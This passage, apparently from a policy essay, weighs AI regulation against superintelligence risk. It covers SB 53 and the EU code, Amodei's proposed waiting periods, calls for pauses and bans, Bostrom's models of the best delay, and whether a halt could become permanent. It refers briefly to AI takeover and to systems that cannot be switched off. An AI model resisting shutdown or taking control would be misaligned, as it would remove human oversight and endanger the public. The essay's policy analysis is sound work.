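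For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation equals about 26 minutes of sales, while the European maximum of $600 million equals about eleven days' worth. The Californian fine is too small to deter a company from breaking the law if a launch is worth more than that. Embarrassment may deter it more, as may the risk that a court will consider the company's broken promise in a later lawsuit.

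The companies' willingness to comply suggests that the burden is tolerable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed the European code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It therefore has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. But easy compliance is also a sign that a law changes little. Winter and Bullock note that the state laws essentially require companies to produce documents like those they were already publishing voluntarily.

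SB 53 does make it illegal for a large developer to break its own published framework, but the developer can word that framework vaguely, or weaken it later as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model so good at hacking. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

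The thresholds may be a bigger problem. Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of this year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. If that count includes the later stages of training, as SB 53's does, California doesn't require a release report for those models, although the law still holds the company to its framework and protects its whistleblowers. From January 2027 a state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. The whistleblower protection also covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks, so other employees who discover a danger have to rely on older laws.

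Nobody can yet say how much harm these laws have prevented. New York's duties haven't started, and the European Commission has had the power to impose fines for only four months. California's emergency services office, which receives the state's incident reports, must publish its first anonymised summary by January 2027. A long list of incidents would suggest that companies are reporting honestly, but an empty one could mean either that nothing serious happened or that nobody reported it.

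## Does the same argument support licensing, a slowdown or a ban?

The argument for acting assumes that some rules impose little burden. Licensing, a slowdown and a ban would impose a heavier one. Anyone who wants one of them has to show that the danger is high enough to justify that burden, that people would use the extra time well, and that the rule would be followed in every country able to build superintelligence. Not knowing when superintelligence will arrive doesn't establish any of these points. It can make a strict measure more urgent for someone who already thinks it justified, but it doesn't show how strict the measure should be.

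### What a year of delay has to achieve

About 170,000 people die every day. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths from its first day, an assumption that favors building it sooner. Delaying it by a year would then lead to about 62 million deaths, or 0.76% of the world's population. If we count only people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by more than 0.76 percentage points.

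Irving puts the chance of a deadly AI takeover at about 50%, so for him a year's delay is worthwhile if it removes at least 1.5% of the danger. For someone who puts the chance at 5%, it has to remove at least 15%. Ball puts the chance at 0.01%, so for him a year's delay wouldn't be worthwhile even if it removed the danger completely. These results are the same whether the delay moves superintelligence from 2028 to 2029 or from 2046 to 2047.

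As in Gan's model, a delay removes danger only if people use the time to make AI safer.

### Amodei's speed limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in September that companies must slow the pace at which they make models more capable, and "make wise use of the time we gain". He argued this although he has personal reasons to want AI soon, as his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

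*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation that would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing and give resident evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block a release, or training inside a company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, and a government agency could extend the wait.

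The power to block models is close to licensing, and it works only if the regulator can tell dangerous models from safe ones. Suppose 5 models in 100 are dangerous, and tests catch 90% of those but also flag 20% of the safe ones. The regulator would block 23 or 24 models, and about four-fifths of them would be safe. That may be acceptable if a missed danger could kill millions and a false alarm delays a safe model by a few months, but it would not be if the worst likely outcome were a costly software failure. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, admits that disputed judgements are unavoidable because risk assessment is poor. He still supports the power because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

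The waiting period deals well with the unknown date because it starts when a company has a much stronger model. Legislators don't need to predict whether that will be in 2027 or 2047, and the waiting period delays nobody until then.

It also delays superintelligence less than people might expect. Lifland estimates that, if the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and AI able to automate nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait voluntarily, and Lifland thinks that using it throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. Delaying a large training run by six weeks while other research continues would gain only two or three days. A legislator should therefore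 judge a pause by how much later dangerous AI would arrive, because the pause's advertised length can be very misleading.

A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today. For someone who puts that risk at 5%, this means removing about one-twentieth of it. Amodei's waiting period is therefore fairly easy to argue for without assuming a very high risk.

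Amodei opposes a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. He writes that they can make the risks very small with the right choices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The complaint matters because a few months are enough only if the safety problem is nearly solved.

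Lifland doubts that anyone will know with high confidence how to make superintelligence safe within a year or two. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume, but only as fast as America needed to go to avoid losing.

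The mathematician Olle Häggström also wants a full stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares AI companies to a driver going 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and he reads Amodei's new offer as slowing to 85. The comparison assumes that the edge is close, which people with long timelines dispute. It also leaves out what the driver does after stopping. The fog remains, so someone has to get out and find the edge, which for AI means making progress on safety that nobody can guarantee.

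### Plan A and the calls for prohibition

The AI Futures Project calls its recommendation Plan A. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040. AI research becomes public, which lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", modelled on nuclear deterrence.

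The group expects companies to build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years if nobody stops them. It wants something like Plan A soon because it doesn't know how much time is left. The uncertain date is a reason to hurry, but the case for an eleven-year slowdown comes from the group's belief that the present race could easily kill everyone or leave a few people in control of the world.

Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence poses. Larsen, another of the plan's six authors, wants development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year. They know that Congress is gridlocked and that relations with China are tense, but think the right policy is still worth recommending to people who probably won't listen. That is reasonable for a research group, but a government also needs to know which part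 of the plan would still be useful if the agreement were never reached.

In a statement in October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in place until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who laid the foundations of modern AI. The statement gave no date for the arrival of superintelligence or for lifting the ban.

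Miotti, who renewed the call for a ban in September 2026, has a good point about not waiting, since a ban is useless once somebody has built a system that can't be switched off. But a much weaker rule could be adopted just as early. To justify a ban, Miotti also needs the premise that no weaker rule would make superintelligence safe enough.

| Position | Main measure | Assumption about dates | What else has to be true |
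|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Testing, power to block models, waits of 60 to 90 days | AI may soon be able to build its successor unaided | Months of extra care can make the danger very small |
| Lifland | An immediate pause, then a deal with China | Dangerous AI is likely before safety research is ready | Safety needs many years, and China will probably have to cooperate |
| AI Futures Project's Plan A | No superintelligence until 2040 | One to ten years without a slowdown | Countries can verify the deal for more than a decade |
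| October 2025 statement and Miotti | Prohibition | Governments still have time to act | The danger outweighs the lost benefits, and the ban holds everywhere |

Not knowing when superintelligence will arrive is a weaker argument for a temporary pause than for the other measures in this table. If superintelligence is twenty years away, researchers would spend a one-year pause in 2027 studying systems that may differ greatly from the dangerous ones. Bostrom adds that people might conclude the pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Starting the pause when AI reaches a particular ability avoids this, provided that somebody detects the ability before it is too late to stop.

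### Models of the best delay

Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how long society should wait. In his 2026 working paper, Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33%.

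The more useful version lets society wait while safety improves. Let m be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), n the rate afterwards (1/1,400), p the chance that an immediate launch kills everyone, and r the rate at which safety research reduces that chance. The wait that gives people the most expected years of life is:

(1/r) × ln[p(m + r) / (m − n)]

If the fraction in the brackets is 1 or less, society should launch at once. For a 50% danger that falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105, the fraction is 2.68 and the best wait is 9.4 years. Bostrom gives results for many combinations, including these:

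| Yearly fall in the danger | Danger now: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In this model, the longest waits come when safety research moves at a moderate pace. If research is fast, the work is soon done, and if it makes no progress, people die during the wait while the danger stays the same. The model therefore offers little support for a slowdown to someone who thinks the danger is high but expects little from safety research, unless the danger is so high that society should never launch superintelligence at all.

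The results also depend on how much people value future years of life. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, discounting future years at 3% lengthens the best wait from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best choice is to launch at once.

### Whose interests count

An 85-year-old with heart disease may not live to see superintelligence if it arrives after a ten-year pause, while a healthy teenager probably will. Bostrom therefore concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst-off makes the best delay shorter.

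He leaves future generations for later work but stresses that they would matter to an overall judgement. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compared the risk of launching AGI with the risk that something else destroys humanity while it waits. He was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and worried that selfish actors would accept even higher risks.

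The next table applies Bostrom's formula to people with different numbers of years left. The last row instead uses Binder's comparison for a planner who cares only about humanity's long-run survival. It assumes that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year until superintelligence removes them. Every row assumes that safety research cuts the danger from superintelligence by 10% a year.

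| Whose interests count | Launch once the danger is down to | Wait if it is now 5% | Wait if it is now 20% | Wait if it is now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with 10 years left | 48% | None | None | 4 months |
| Someone with 40 years left | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Someone with 60 years left | 13% | None | 4 years | 13 years |
| All future generations | 0.9% | 16 years | 29 years | 38 years |

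If the danger is 5%, the people in the first three rows would launch today and the planner in the last would wait 16 years. They differ only in whose lives they count, since they all assume the same date, danger and rate of safety progress. Voters and governments rarely give much weight to people who may live thousands of years from now, so the planner's reasoning is unlikely to persuade a legislature by itself.

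Bostrom's model also uses too high a death rate. He assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, because that gives an average of 40 years left. But 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.76% of the population a year, since most people alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. A short delay would therefore mean fewer than a third as many deaths as the model assumes. With the actual death rate, society should launch once the danger is down to about 6%, not 19%. That threshold would rise as today's population aged, but for a 20% danger the best wait would still be several years instead of eight months. This makes a slowdown considerably more attractive, even for someone who counts only existing people.

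### When to pause

These calculations all assume that superintelligence could be launched today. In another model, Bostrom adds a period before AGI is possible and assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the real system to study. If the danger starts at 80% and AGI is already available, the best pause is 6.3 years. If AGI becomes available in ten years, and safety research cuts the danger by 5% a year until then, the best pause is 1.3 years. An earlier arrival can justify a longer pause because less of the safety work has been done.

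Bostrom concludes that society should move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the danger is 50%. If people could speed up development without limit, the best policy in his model would be to reach AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Lifland wants to pause now. They disagree about when a year of safety research is most productive, and about whether anyone could still stop at the last moment.

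Bostrom's plan depends more on government than it first seems. He would like the leading company to pause voluntarily until a rival catches up, which needs no regulator. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, too short for a pause of 1.3 years. Unless competitors agreed to stop too, the leader would have to resume development or lose its position.

Testing would help in either case, but only if whoever decides whether to launch would act on a bad result. Bostrom models tests that more dangerous systems fail more often. In all eight of his scenarios, using the results to decide whether to launch or wait does better than fixing a date in advance. In one scenario, this adds about a year and a half to the wait and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it brings the launch forward by two years.

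### Rivals and concentrated power

A country can slow down alone only while its lead lasts. Amodei's waiting period might fit within a lead of several months, but Plan A and a ban need the agreement of every country that could catch up. Bostrom warns that if they didn't all agree, work might continue in secret or move to the least cooperative states. An exemption for national security could push the work into the military, with less public oversight.

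Plan A is meant to prevent this through openness. Kokotajlo wants companies to disclose everything except the numbers that make up their models, so that outsiders can check their work. Published methods would also help a secret project, which is one reason Anthropic removed so much from METR's report. The plan therefore depends on inspectors finding hidden computers. This will be harder if developers can train dangerous models on smaller clusters, which Anthropic's disclosure about its recent models suggests may be possible.

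Strict rules also give a great deal of power to whoever enforces them. Reece (2026) quotes the technology newsletter Stratechery, whose author finds the idea of a global regulator of intelligence so repellent that they would rather "roll the dice". They argue that living freely matters as well as surviving. Bostrom fears that the machinery needed to enforce a ban could make the future more totalitarian. These are good reasons to limit what inspectors may look at and to let courts review their decisions, but weaker reasons to do nothing, because the AI Futures Project expects an unregulated race to leave a tiny group in control of the only superintelligences.

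Leaving the pace to companies also concentrates power. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects that Anthropic is winning the race it offers to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead may gain from a speed limit that keeps its rivals behind. That doesn't make the limit wrong, but it is a reason for someone other than Anthropic to set it.

### Could a halt become permanent?

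Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, thinks people worry far too much about over-regulating AI. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she calls the stakes of over-regulation minuscule compared with those of under-regulation. She counts the accidental slowdown that badly aimed rules will often cause as one of those smaller stakes. She also thinks a halt is unlikely to last for an extremely long time. Refusing a halt for fear of it lasting that long seems to her like a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

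wolajacy (2026) takes the opposite view in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a LessWrong essay published twenty days later. wolajacy argues that AI progress depends on improving chips and huge investment, and that investors are easily frightened, so a pause would probably end the boom, which would be hard to restart. wolajacy also argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction, and that now may be the best chance anyone will get to develop it.

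Their disagreement about permanence can decide whether a halt is worthwhile. Suppose a halt would reduce the danger from 20% to 10%. On Bostrom's assumptions about lifespans, and ignoring deaths during the halt, it would benefit existing people overall if its chance of becoming permanent were below about 11%. If it would reduce the danger from 5% to 2.5%, the chance of permanence would have to be below 3%. Grace's conclusion is therefore safest when the danger is high, because when the danger is low, even a small chance of a permanent halt can outweigh the benefit.

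History gives some support to both the view that a halt would be temporary and the view that it would last. Funding for AI research collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and recovered both times. But although Europe's de facto moratorium on new GM crops lasted less than six years, farmers there still grow only one, an insect-resistant maize. Superintelligence would offer far greater benefits than that crop, so the pressure to restart would be much stronger. Bostrom suggests that a halt could still last if the people in charge, and then their successors, were always healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades.

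Better chips also weaken the claim that restarting would be hard. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $60 million after a ten-year halt. Far more companies and governments could then afford it, so wolajacy's permanent winter would be difficult to maintain. But cheaper computing could also make AI advance much more suddenly after the halt than if development had never stopped, a danger Bostrom also lists.
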